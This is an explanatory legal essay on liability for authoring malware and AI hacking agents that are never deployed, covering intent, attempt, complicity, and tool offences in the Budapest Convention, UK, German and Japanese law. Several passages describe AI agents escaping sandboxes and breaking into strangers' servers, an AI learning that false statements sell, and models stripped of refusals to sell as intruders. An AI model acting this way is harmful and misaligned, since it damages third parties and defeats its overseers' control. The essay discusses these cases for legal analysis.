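# Legal liability for creating harmful autonomous software that its authors never deploy

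## The acts and states of mind that the law looks at

Malware, or malicious software, breaks into computers, damages them or spreads across them without the owners' permission. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without further commands. Hacking laws developed around people who launch such programs against others, but many people write them without doing so. A student might build a worm to find out whether the idea works, a security researcher might write an attack to test a defence, and a programmer might sell a break-in program to strangers without ever touching a victim's computer. Companies also now train artificial intelligence (AI) models that can find and exploit security holes, and run them in tests that they expect to be harmless.

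All of these people and companies are authors, whether they wrote the code or trained the model. None of them set out to deploy the software, that is, to run it against real targets or release it for use. Broadly, an author can still be liable if the author's earlier act is itself a crime, or if intention, help to a criminal, or carelessness ties the author to later harm. Which of these applies depends on what the author did and the author's state of mind at the time.

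### The acts

An author can write a program, keep it, publish it, sell it, run it in a test or release it. An author who only writes and keeps the program retains control of it. Publishing lets anyone copy it, so the author no longer knows who has it or why. Selling transfers it to a particular buyer, often after a discussion of what the buyer wants it for, and that discussion can become evidence. A careful tester runs the program in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which software cannot reach outside systems. Releasing the program, by setting it loose on a network or putting it into service, is deployment.

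Crimes generally have an outward part, the *actus reus* (guilty act), and an inward part, the *mens rea* (guilty mind). The textbook chapter *Actus Reus* explains that the outward part begins with a voluntary act or, rarely, a failure to act, so bad thoughts alone are not a crime. Keeping a program can count as an act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for legislatures to copy, possession is an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or knew of it for long enough to have got rid of it. A student who keeps a home-made worm on a laptop meets that test, but someone unaware that a stranger infected their laptop last night does not. A failure to act, such as an author seeing a program escape from a test and warning nobody, can be punished only if the offence expressly covers the failure or some other law imposes a duty to act.

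The basic British hacking offence shows how the act and the state of mind combine. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, the act is complete once a person causes any computer, even their own, to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The person must also know that the access is unauthorised, but need not succeed in gaining it. A researcher who runs the same commands against a machine she owns does not commit this offence, because she has authorised the access.

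### Four grades of fault

Older statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The Model Penal Code replaced these words with four grades of culpability, from most to least blameworthy. The Code is not itself law, but its scheme is the dominant one in American criminal law, according to Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*. Other countries divide culpability slightly differently.

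Suppose a worm gets into a hospital's network and stops its computers. The author's state of mind could differ from case to case even if the program were identical.

An author acts with intent ("purposely" in the Model Penal Code) when the result is the author's conscious object, as when someone with a grudge against a hospital writes a worm to shut it down.

An author acts with knowledge when she is aware that the result is practically certain. For example, she knowingly crashes a hospital's computers if she releases a worm on its network only to collect passwords, after seeing in trials that it crashes every machine it enters.

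Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. For example, the author would be reckless if he suspected that a cable still connected his test laboratory to the hospital, but ran the worm anyway because checking would take all afternoon.

An author is negligent if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not, for example because she never thought about cables when any competent tester would have. Under the Code, this too must be a gross failure to be a crime, not an ordinary slip.

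Some smaller rules in the Code matter a good deal for software. If an offence states no grade of fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. A conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, so an employee who writes a worm to release only if the company fires him already has the intent. A person who is aware of a high probability that something is true is treated as knowing it, unless he actually believes the opposite. This makes it harder for a seller to deny knowledge by deliberately not asking what the buyer plans to do. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence.

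The Code also requires fault for each element of the offence separately. A person can intend to run a program without knowing that it is reaching somebody else's computer, and much of the argument about escaped software is about that difference. Legislatures can drop the fault requirement altogether, but under the Code they have to make that purpose plain, except for minor violations.

### Preparatory offences

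Some crimes, called inchoate offences, are complete before anyone suffers harm. The main ones are attempt, conspiracy (agreeing with others to commit a crime) and soliciting or encouraging another person to commit one. They typically require intent.

Liability for attempt depends partly on how close the person has come to committing the crime. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an act "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. The American model, *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that the person plans to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The American wording covers earlier conduct. Possessing materials specially designed for the unlawful use may suffice, and a worm tailored to one bank's systems looks very much like such material. Under the English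 wording, writing the same worm would probably still be preparation, and the attempt would begin somewhere nearer the launch. Both tests require the author to intend a crime, so writing a worm that its author means never to release is not an attempt.

Under both texts, an author who launches an attack is guilty of an attempt even if the attack could not have succeeded, for example because the target had already closed the security hole. Under the Code, giving up the plan can be a defence if the author does so completely and voluntarily. Giving up because the police have started asking questions does not qualify, nor does postponing the attack until a better moment.

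Legislatures sometimes criminalize even earlier conduct, such as possessing or making the tools for a crime, and burglar's tools are the old example. In New York it is a misdemeanour to possess a tool commonly used for break-ins, in circumstances that show an intent to use it for one or knowledge that somebody else intends to. CYB3RCRIM3's *Burglar's Tools* (2008), a blog post by the law professor Susan Brenner, describes this as in effect an attempt to attempt a crime. Connecticut also punishes making such tools, and Brenner explains that offence differently. The maker resembles an accomplice of the burglars who later use the tool, but has no particular burglary in mind, so the law imposes a smaller penalty than it would on a true accomplice.

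Tool offences for software, which punish making, possessing or supplying a harmful program even if nobody uses it, rest on the same reasoning. Brenner had doubts about applying that reasoning to software, which seems far more ambiguous than a burglar's kit. A thief and a tester hired by a system's owner can use the same program to break in, and people in the trade call such programs dual-use tools. In a later piece, Brenner (2009) saw the case for arresting someone before the break-in, but weighed against it free speech, legitimate research and, again, the ambiguity of the software. Ambiguity seems her strongest objection because it affects every prosecution. When the purpose is not clear from the program itself, the court has to find it in the author's messages, advertisements and customers.

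### Complicity

An author who passes a program to someone else may share the guilt for what that person does with it. US federal law punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence as if they had committed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), the offence must have been completed, and the helper must have embraced the other person's crime and consciously done something to help it succeed. If the recipient never runs the program, there is no offence for the author to be complicit in.

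English law is similar on the state of mind. According to Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an accessory must encourage or assist the crime and intend to do so. If the intention is there, very little help is enough. Krook cites a Court of Appeal case, *R v Giannetto*, for the example that a husband who hears that a man means to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has given enough encouragement. Without the intention, even substantial business with people who break the law may leave a supplier innocent, at least in the United States. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit by Mexico against American gun makers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the Court's reasoning that a manufacturer is not an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to keep within the law.

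A person can sometimes be liable for helping with a crime that is never completed. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who does something designed to help someone else commit a crime is guilty of attempt even if the other person never tries to commit it. The English attempt statute excludes aiding and abetting, but England has separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime.

### Criminal and civil liability

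In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and the result may be a fine or prison. In a civil case the injured party normally sues for money or for an order to stop. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, gives the standard of proof as beyond reasonable doubt for a crime and the balance of probabilities for most civil claims.

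The usual civil claim against a careless author would be negligence. The claimant has to show that the author owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused reasonably foreseeable harm. The claimant does not have to prove a guilty mind, and an ordinary failure to take reasonable care is enough, whereas the Model Penal Code requires a gross one. Because negligence requires harm, nobody can sue over a worm that never leaves the student's laptop, and only criminal law can apply to its author. Committing a crime does not automatically make someone liable for damages either. In the United States, aiding someone else's federal crime creates civil liability only where Congress has expressly provided for it.

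### Harm that no person ordered

According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions on computers itself, may choose a step that nobody asked for. The agent cannot be guilty of anything, because it is not a legal person and, as Krook points out, has no mind in the legal sense.

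The law looks for the acts and state of mind of a human being or a company. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered an AI browser that shops on Amazon for its users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking statute. The judges confined the ruling to the record before them and to the meaning of "access", in a passage reproduced in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) identifies the remaining difficulty for software that runs on its own as working out which person did the accessing.

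Even when there is a person who might be liable, that person may lack the state of mind the offence requires. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system writes to investors without a human checking the letters. The system learns that false statements sell better. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. Nobody at the company knew of any particular false statement, so knowledge is hard to prove. Recklessness would require that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, but the company may have thought the risk remote.

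A further problem is that a company has no mind of its own, so the law generally attributes to it the state of mind of its people. In the United States, corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. The person closest to the harm can then be blamed. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the case to show how autonomous decisions separate the people behind a system from the guilty mind that the law requires.

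A claim can also fail on causation. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the defendant may reply that the system's unpredicted behaviour broke the chain of causation. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. The makers could argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury, but only the general risk has to be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism, and a robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant could obviously hurt one. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty.

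In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap", which Krook describes as arising when a machine acts in ways that its maker could neither foresee nor control, so that nobody is responsible. The gap looks wide for crimes of intent or knowledge, but it is much narrower for recklessness and negligence, which depend on the risk that people took rather than on what the machine did. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports comments on both points, collected after AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thought an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company. On recklessness and negligence, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison with a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The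 Law Commission cautions that a gap is not in itself a fault in the law, since plenty of harm done by humans also leaves nobody liable.

### Four cases

A student writes a worm to see whether it would spread. She keeps it on an encrypted drive and shows it to no one. She has no target, no accomplice and no plan to release it. The laws on attempt and complicity therefore do not apply, and she has committed a crime only if her country punishes making or keeping the program itself.

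A researcher finds a security hole in widely used software and publishes a working prototype of the attack so that defenders can check their own machines. He is quite sure that criminals will download it too, though he does not know which ones and wishes they would not.

A programmer sells a tool that takes remote control of other computers, but never uses it himself. Some of his buyers are network administrators managing their own machines. Others are thieves, and one of them occasionally asks him for technical support.

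A laboratory puts an AI agent in a sandbox to measure how well it can hack. The agent escapes and breaks into another company's servers to get something it needs for the task. The intrusion has a victim, but nobody wanted it to happen. What the staff knew about the sandbox's weaknesses and the agent's earlier behavior will matter more than what they were trying to do.

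## Offences of making or supplying hacking tools

Whether the student with the encrypted worm has committed a crime depends on her country's offences on hacking tools. Many of these offences stem from the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe (an organisation of European states, separate from the European Union) opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan have all joined it. The Budapest Convention obliges each member state to create certain offences in its own law, but does not itself make anyone guilty of a crime. Article 6, "Misuse of devices", covers hacking tools.

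### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a collected edition of the treaty and its later guidance, lists production, sale, procurement for use, import, distribution "or otherwise making available". An author who writes a program and shows it to nobody has therefore already done one of the listed acts, production. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which accompanies the treaty but does not bind the courts, describes distribution as actively passing something on and making available as putting it online for others to use, which includes compiling links to it.

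These acts are offences only if they involve one of two things. The first is a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offence under Articles 2 to 5. Those articles cover unauthorised access, interception of private transmissions, damage to data and serious interference with a working system. The second is a password, access code or similar data that opens a computer system. The "primarily" test does not apply to passwords. Because a password works the same way for its owner and for a thief, liability depends almost entirely on intention.

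Article 6 requires that the author produce or supply the tool intentionally, and also intend that someone use it to commit one of the four kinds of offence. The explanatory report calls this second requirement "specific (i.e. direct) intent", and says the drafters added it to avoid criminalising people who make such devices for legitimate purposes. The student lacks this intent because she does not plan for anyone to use her worm. The researcher who publishes a working attack and hopes criminals will not use it also lacks it, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the report leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and some legal systems treat a person who is certain of a result as intending it. An author who is certain that buyers will commit crimes is therefore at greater risk of liability than one who only suspects it.

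Possession is a separate offence under paragraph 1(b) and requires the same criminal purpose. A state may make people liable only if they possess at least a certain number of items. According to the report, this is because the number bears directly on proving intent. A person might have an innocent reason for keeping one stranger's password, but probably not for keeping forty thousand.

Article 6 applies only to acts done "without right". Under paragraph 2, it imposes no liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The report gives the example of "cracking-devices" that companies build to test their own products. The word "authorised" limits this protection. Someone who writes a program to probe strangers' systems without permission, meaning only to warn them about security holes, still intends unauthorised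 access, which a state may punish whatever the motive. For legal protection, such researchers therefore have to rely mainly on the law on access, or on a special defence, rather than on Article 6.

Paragraph 3 lets a state opt out of most of the article, except the offence of selling, distributing or otherwise making available passwords and access data. A country can therefore belong to the Budapest Convention and have no offence of writing malware. The Council of Europe's commentary attributes the opt-out to disagreement among the drafting states about whether the offence was needed for every kind of computer crime. The United States used it to exclude tools designed for damaging data or disrupting systems, which is much of what people ordinarily call malware. Germany excluded possession. Japan limited its obligation to offences in its own statutes, including its crime of creating a computer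 virus.

Article 11 of the Convention also requires states to punish aiding and abetting the tool offence, so a person who intentionally helps an author build a criminal tool can be guilty even if no attack ever takes place. But the article does not require states to punish attempts at the offence, so trying and failing to write a virus need not be a crime.

### The compromise on dual-use tools

The drafters wanted to act "at the source". They reason in their commentary that hackers need tools, which creates a strong incentive to acquire them and may lead to a black market. They compare Article 6 with the 1929 Geneva Convention on counterfeiting currency and with newer European rules on devices for watching pay television without paying. The counterfeiting comparison works only in part, because hacking tools can have lawful uses, whereas hardly anyone has a lawful use for banknote printing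 plates.

The drafters debated at length whether the offence should cover dual-use tools. One proposal would have excluded them altogether by covering only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime. The drafters thought this too narrow, because prosecutors would face "insurmountable difficulties of proof" and the offence would rarely apply. Almost any defendant could name one lawful use for the program. The opposite proposal would have covered every device, including those made and sold legally. The drafters rejected this too, because guilt would then depend entirely on the defendant's state of mind. They compromised on devices designed or adapted "primarily" for crime. The court looks at the purpose for which the device was "objectively" designed or adapted, and according to the commentary, this alone "will usually exclude dual-use devices".

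On this reading, Article 6 does not cover an ordinary network scanner, even when a criminal owns it. It may cover a scanner that someone has modified to break into machines and conceal its activity, because adapting a program counts as well as designing one.

The "primarily" test gives a clear answer for some software, such as botnets, which are networks of infected computers under somebody else's remote control. Nobody can build a botnet without infecting other people's machines. In the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), a collection of agreed readings by the committee of states that oversees the Convention, the committee concluded that every botnet meets the test and that programs for creating or running one also fall under Article 6.

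Dual-use tools are harder to classify. The blog post *New directive on attacks against information systems* (2013) describes the hacking tool and the testing tool as "in all likelihood, the same software". If that is right, the code alone cannot show what its author primarily designed it for. A court has to look at evidence such as the manual, the price list and the functions the author chose to add, for example one that switches off a victim's antivirus protection. Much of this evidence also bears on intention, so the objective test is less independent of the author's mind than the drafters hoped. It still gives an innocent author a second line of defence, which is missing under the national laws that dropped the test.

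### The European Union and United Nations versions

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) gave member states until September 2015 to bring their laws into line with it. Article 7 repeats most of the Budapest wording, including the acts, the "primarily" test for programs and the intention that someone use the tool for an offence, but it has no possession offence. It also has no equivalent of the Budapest opt-out, so the member states it binds (Denmark stayed outside) must have an offence of producing hacking programs with criminal intent. States may leave out minor cases, but for all others the maximum prison sentence must be at least two years.

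The Directive protects authorised testing in its preamble, not in a separate article. The Council of Europe's commentary on the Budapest Convention relied mainly on a device's design to exclude dual-use tools from the offence. The Directive's preamble relies instead on direct intent, because even a tool "particularly suitable" for an attack may have a legitimate origin. It adds that a person whom a company assigns to test its security commits no offence. The Directive's approach seems more realistic about software, but a tester may have to convince an investigator of what she meant to do.

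The newest treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The negotiators changed little in the text, which appears in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Article 11 keeps "designed or adapted primarily", the double requirement of intention, the exclusion for authorised testing and the right to opt out. It adds "obtaining" to the list of acts and drops the option of requiring a minimum number of items for possession. Article 11 would clearly cover someone who downloads a break-in program for criminal use without making or selling anything.

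The UN Convention is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by early December 2026, but only three had ratified. The United States has not signed. The United Nations' official record of signatures and reservations, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, listed the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in July. Azerbaijan has already used the opt-out. It will treat minor tool cases as lesser violations and impose criminal liability only where serious harm results, which nearly abandons the idea that the crime is complete before anyone attacks.

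Some governments want to add offences through a supplementary protocol, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers criminal use of AI and a Chinese proposal that could make providers of technical support, advertising and payment services liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. The Chinese standard is close to negligence and would be a large departure from Article 11. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a real gap before anyone writes new offences.

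### The United Kingdom: section 3A

Parliament created the British hacking tool offence in 2006 by inserting section 3A into the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* (2006) describe the section as three offences, each with a maximum of two years in prison. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply "any article" intending it to be used to commit, or help to commit, one of the Act's main hacking offences, which are unauthorised access, impairing a computer, and causing or risking serious damage. "Article" includes any program or data in electronic form.

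The section does not require that a tool be designed primarily for committing offences. An ordinary text editor is an article, so a person who supplies one intending that a thief use it to alter stolen records would satisfy the wording. For making a tool, British law has adopted the model that the Budapest drafters rejected, in which liability depends on the defendant's state of mind and not on the tool's design. The treaty permits this because it sets only a minimum.

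Under the second offence, a person is guilty if he supplies or offers to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for a hacking offence, even if he does not want that to happen. Making an article still requires intent, so a programmer who writes a break-in program and keeps it at home commits no offence merely by believing that criminals would want it. He does commit one if he emails it to a stranger with the same belief. The distinction is sensible in principle, because the author can no longer prevent the program's misuse once he has sent it. But it exposes researchers who publish working attacks to liability, whereas the Budapest text protects them by requiring direct intent.

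The third offence, obtaining a tool, at first covered only people who did so with a view to its being supplied for criminal use. Parliament widened it in 2015 to include people who intend to use the tool themselves, and the official notes on *Section 42* of the amending Act link the change to Article 7 of the EU Directive.

Nobody has defined "likely" in the Act, which makes the guidance to prosecutors important. The Crown Prosecution Service tells them that possession alone is no offence and that a supplier must believe in the criminal use, mere suspicion being too little. They should look at what the article does and at how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Sending a program to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is different from posting it openly. Five further questions follow:

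- Did the author develop the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a computer misuse offence?
- Is it on sale widely, through legitimate commercial channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial base of installations?
- How does the use in the offence compare with the original intended purpose?

The first question combines "primarily" and "sole", which the Budapest drafters had treated as competing tests. Established products do better on the next three. A commercial testing suite with thousands of customers does well on all of them, while a better tool that one researcher finished last week does badly through no fault of its author.

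Goncalo Esteves, of Essex, was almost purely a supplier. He sold "crypters", programs that disguise malware from antivirus software, and ran a website where customers could test whether their malware would be detected. A crypter does not itself break into computers, but the Computer Misuse Act also covers articles that "assist in" an offence. Esteves pleaded guilty to two computer misuse charges and one of money laundering, and a London court sentenced him to two years in prison in February 2018.

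Between the ages of 16 and 18, Adam Mudd wrote a program for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. He sold it to others and sometimes used it himself. Attackers used it about 1.7 million times, against well over half a million addresses. The judge gave him two years' detention, and the Court of Appeal upheld the custodial sentence but cut it to 21 months. The Crown Prosecution Service's summary lists his offences as unauthorised access, impairing computers and concealing criminal property, and does not mention section 3A. Another young attacker, Lewys Martin, pleaded guilty under section 3A, but also to three other hacking offences, which arose from attacks on university and police websites, among others. His two-year sentence was upheld on appeal.

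These cases suggest that section 3A adds little when the author also attacks people, because impairing a computer already carries up to ten years in prison. The offence matters most for someone like Esteves, because prosecutors would otherwise have had to connect him to particular crimes by particular customers.

### Germany: section 202c

Germany's version came into force in August 2007, and critics soon named it the "hacker paragraph". Section 202c of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares an offence of data espionage or data interception by producing, obtaining, selling, passing on or otherwise making available passwords or "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". Other sections extend it to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and has been two years since 2015, the lowest maximum the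 EU Directive allows.

The word "primarily" is missing here too, and security professionals feared that "purpose" might mean any use somebody could make of a program. The concept of intention in German criminal law added to the worry because it ordinarily covers someone who sees a result as possible and accepts it. This is much wider than the direct intent in the Budapest Convention. A lecturer who gave a scanning tool to a full class might fear that he had accepted the possibility of a student misusing it.

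Three people challenged the new law in the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a company that tests clients' security, a university teacher who gave his students a network scanner, and a private user of similar software. In May 2009 the court refused to hear their complaints because section 202c did not cover what they were doing and so did not affect them directly. A program falls under the section only if its author developed or modified it intending people to use it for crime, and there is objective evidence of that intention. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough, so ordinary dual-use tools are not covered. The security company also worked with real malware that it had collected from dubious sources, but the court held that its staff were not preparing a crime, because they attacked only systems whose owners had agreed.

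This interpretation brought German law close to the Budapest test. It gives less firm protection than a statute would, since a refusal to hear a complaint does not bind the criminal courts as a full judgment does. Still, a prosecutor would need a good reason to depart from it.

Reform efforts have focused on the offence of unauthorised access. In November 2024 the Federal Ministry of Justice published a draft that would have made access lawful if it was necessary to find a security hole and the person intended to report the hole to those responsible. Since section 202c punishes preparing an offence, narrowing the access offence would also have narrowed the tool offence. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed when that parliament ended. The coalition that took office in 2025 again promised legal certainty for security research.

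### The argument over punishing preparation

One argument for tool offences is that they avoid a problem of proof. A seller of malware rarely knows which customer will attack which victim, and the ordinary law of complicity is hard to apply without a completed crime that the seller meant to help. Another argument is the scale of the harm that one program can cause. Customers whom Mudd never met used his program in more than a million attacks. Waiting until victims appear is a poor policy if one arrest at the start would have prevented most of the harm, and some people who write such programs live in a different country from everyone who uses them.

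The first objection to section 3A is that it covers people who have not yet harmed anyone. A programmer who writes a virus to punish a former employer, then changes his mind overnight and deletes it, has still committed the offence, because he made the virus intending to use it. Section 3A has no equivalent of the Model Penal Code's defence for people who abandon an attempt. Prosecutors would probably never hear of him, and might well not charge him if they did, but an offence that relies on this to spare him is broader than its purpose requires.

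Convictions of genuine testers for making tools are hard to find, but critics can show that such laws have made some defenders more cautious. In Germany, where critics were most alarmed, the editor of the computer magazine *iX* reported himself to prosecutors in 2008 for distributing a disc of security tools, and they declined to take the case further. Some German researchers had taken attack code off their websites in 2007, before any court had explained what the new section meant. A defender can also suffer a good deal without being convicted, since the police may seize her computers for months while they work out what she intended.

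In *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’*, the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, objected to the revised prosecution guidance. In exercising their discretion, prosecutors are told to weigh matters such as the damage to victims and the sophistication of the methods, including any steps to hide the suspect's identity. The campaign finds that the guidance falls short of what the Criminal Law Reform Now Network, a group of academics and legal experts, had recommended. The objection is fair. The listed factors include the suspect's financial motive, age and mental health, but not whether the suspect was trying to make anyone safer, and prosecutors consider them only once there is enough evidence to prosecute.

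Supply offences are most open to the criticism that they catch honest defenders when belief in likely misuse is enough for guilt. If the law requires direct intent, an honest defender commits no offence, though she may have to convince an investigator of that, as innocent suspects do throughout criminal law. If belief is enough, she may be guilty, because any sensible person who publishes a working attack on popular software believes that some criminal will probably try it. Britain could keep most of the benefit of section 3A by adding the Budapest Convention's "primarily" test, or a defence for security work, to the supply offence.

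### General-purpose AI agents and the "primarily" test

These laws do not exclude AI. The Council of Europe says the Budapest Convention uses technology-neutral language so that its offences can apply to future technologies, and Anjum and Abdalla make the same point about the UN Convention. An AI model running on a computer is in any case a program, data, or both.

A general-purpose agent would nonetheless fail the "primarily" test in most cases. Its developer designed it to write software, answer questions and run errands on a computer, and its ability to find security holes came with its ability to understand code. Under the Budapest approach it is a dual-use device, even if it is better at breaking into systems than any program written by a criminal, because the test concerns the device's main purpose rather than how dangerous it is. A developer's own measurements showing that a model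 can hack would therefore prove only that it is suitable for hacking, which the German court held to be insufficient.

The word "adapted" could bring a modified model within the offence. Suppose someone takes a freely available model, trains it further on break-ins, removes its refusals, connects it to a stolen list of passwords and sells it as an automatic intruder. The original model still fails the test, but the modified package probably meets it, and the seller's advertisements would show the intention. Retraining might not even be necessary. A standing set of instructions and a few connected attack programs can turn a general agent into a specialised one, and a court could reasonably treat the whole assembly as the device.

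Laboratories also adapt models for hacking when they test them, sometimes by switching off safeguards and supplying attack tools. They do this to break into machines that they own or have permission to attack, so under Article 6(2) the tool is not for committing an offence. If the agent later escapes and attacks a stranger, the laboratory does not become guilty of making a criminal tool, because the offence depends on what people intended when they made it.

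An agent may also write a new attack program during a task. That program could easily meet the "primarily" test, since breaking into a particular server may be all it does. But no human being intended anyone to use it for a crime. Article 12 of the Convention, which makes a company liable where poor supervision by its leaders made an offence possible, does not solve this problem because it applies only if a human being committed the offence under the company's authority.

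Section 3A of the British Act is stricter in its wording, because the supply offence covers any article. A company that releases a capable model for millions of people to download surely believes that some of them are likely to use it for unauthorised access, and on a literal reading, supplying the model with that belief is an offence. However, the prosecution guidance counts wide legitimate use and a large number of installations in the supplier's favour, and it is difficult to imagine a prosecutor bringing such a case against an ordinary release. The developer's protection therefore depends on the guidance and on a court's willingness to read "likely" as referring to the article's typical use. A company would be in a much worse position if it released a model with few lawful users after its own staff had warned that criminals were the main customers.

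## Japan's crime of creating a computer virus

Of the countries covered here, Japan comes closest to punishing an author simply for writing harmful software. Creating a computer virus has been a separate crime there since July 2011, and in 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man whose program had apparently never reached anyone else's computer. Mieno's *不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪をめぐる一考察* explains that the legislature enacted the crime so that Japan could ratify the Budapest Convention. The crime's wording differs considerably from that of the Convention's Article 6.

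### Articles 168-2 and 168-3 of the Penal Code

Japanese Law Translation's English version of the *Penal Code* (1907) translates these articles as referring to electronic records that give "unauthorized commands"; the articles do not use the word "virus". Such commands stop a computer from doing what its user intends, or make it act against that intention. "Improper commands" is closer to how the courts read the phrase, because they ask whether a command is acceptable as well as whether the user agreed to it.

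*いわゆるコンピュータ・ウイルスに関する罪について*, a Ministry of Justice note by the officials who drafted the law, explains that worms, spyware and Trojan horses (harmful programs that pose as harmless ones) can all qualify as computer viruses. So can source code, the human-readable text of a program, even on paper, if the program is complete in substance.

Creating such a program, or providing it to someone who knows what it is, carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The penalty is the same for using it, which means putting it where it can run on the computer of someone who does not know what it is. Acquiring or storing it carries up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The law punishes attempted use but not attempted creation, so a programmer who abandons a half-written worm has not broken it.

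The ministry says the law protects the public's trust in computer programs, and compares the offence to forging documents rather than treating it as preparation for a worse crime. The comparison to forgery seems strained for a virus on a private drive, since a file that nobody else knows about doesn't damage anyone's trust. Preventing harm is a more convincing reason for punishing its author.

### The purpose requirement

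An author is guilty only if she creates the program "without legitimate grounds" and for the purpose of running it on another person's computer. The ministry interprets the second condition as requiring that she intend to put the program where it could run on the computer of someone who does not know it is malware and does not want to run it. A tester who writes a virus to run on her own machine, or on a client's machine with the client's consent, does not meet this condition.

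A 2005 bill lacked the words "without legitimate grounds". A comparison table from the Ministry of Justice shows that officials added them after critics warned that the law might punish people who develop and test antivirus software. According to the drafters' note, the words only clarify what the purpose requirement already achieves. Both the phrase and the purpose requirement protect someone who finds a virus and sends it to a research institute, saying what it is.

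The purpose must exist when the author creates the program. If she wrote it for a proper reason and a thief later turns it into a weapon, she is not guilty of creating a virus. But someone who finishes a worm meaning to release it is guilty even if she deletes it afterwards, as in Britain. The student who wrote a worm only to see whether it would spread is innocent in Japan, as long as she meant to try it only on her own machines. If she later decided to release it and kept it on her drive while waiting for a good moment, she would be guilty of storing it.

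The ministry's answers to public questions, *いわゆるサイバー刑法に関するＱ＆Ａ*, confirm that a programmer who introduces a bug by mistake commits no crime under these articles, because the offence requires intention. A person whose computer someone else has infected commits no crime either.

### The Coinhive case

In the leading case, the code did run on strangers' computers, but it had so little effect that they did not notice. In September 2017 a man who ran a website about music made with voice-synthesising software added code from a service called Coinhive. The code made each visitor's computer perform calculations for a cryptocurrency, known as mining, while the visitor was on the site. Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds and he received 70%. He limited how much of the processor the code could use, but did not tell visitors it was running.

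On 30 October somebody told him that running Coinhive without users' consent seemed a very grey area. He replied that he disagreed but would look into asking for consent. He left the code unchanged until 8 November, and prosecutors charged him with storing an improper program on his server during those ten days.

apple502j, in *What's the Coinhive case?*, recounts that police raided his home and that a summary court, which can impose fines without a full trial, fined him 100,000 yen. He contested the fine. The Yokohama District Court acquitted him in March 2019, the Tokyo High Court convicted him in February 2020 and again set the fine at 100,000 yen, and the Supreme Court unanimously acquitted him on 20 January 2022. The judgment, in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), sets out two tests, and a program must fail both to count as a virus.

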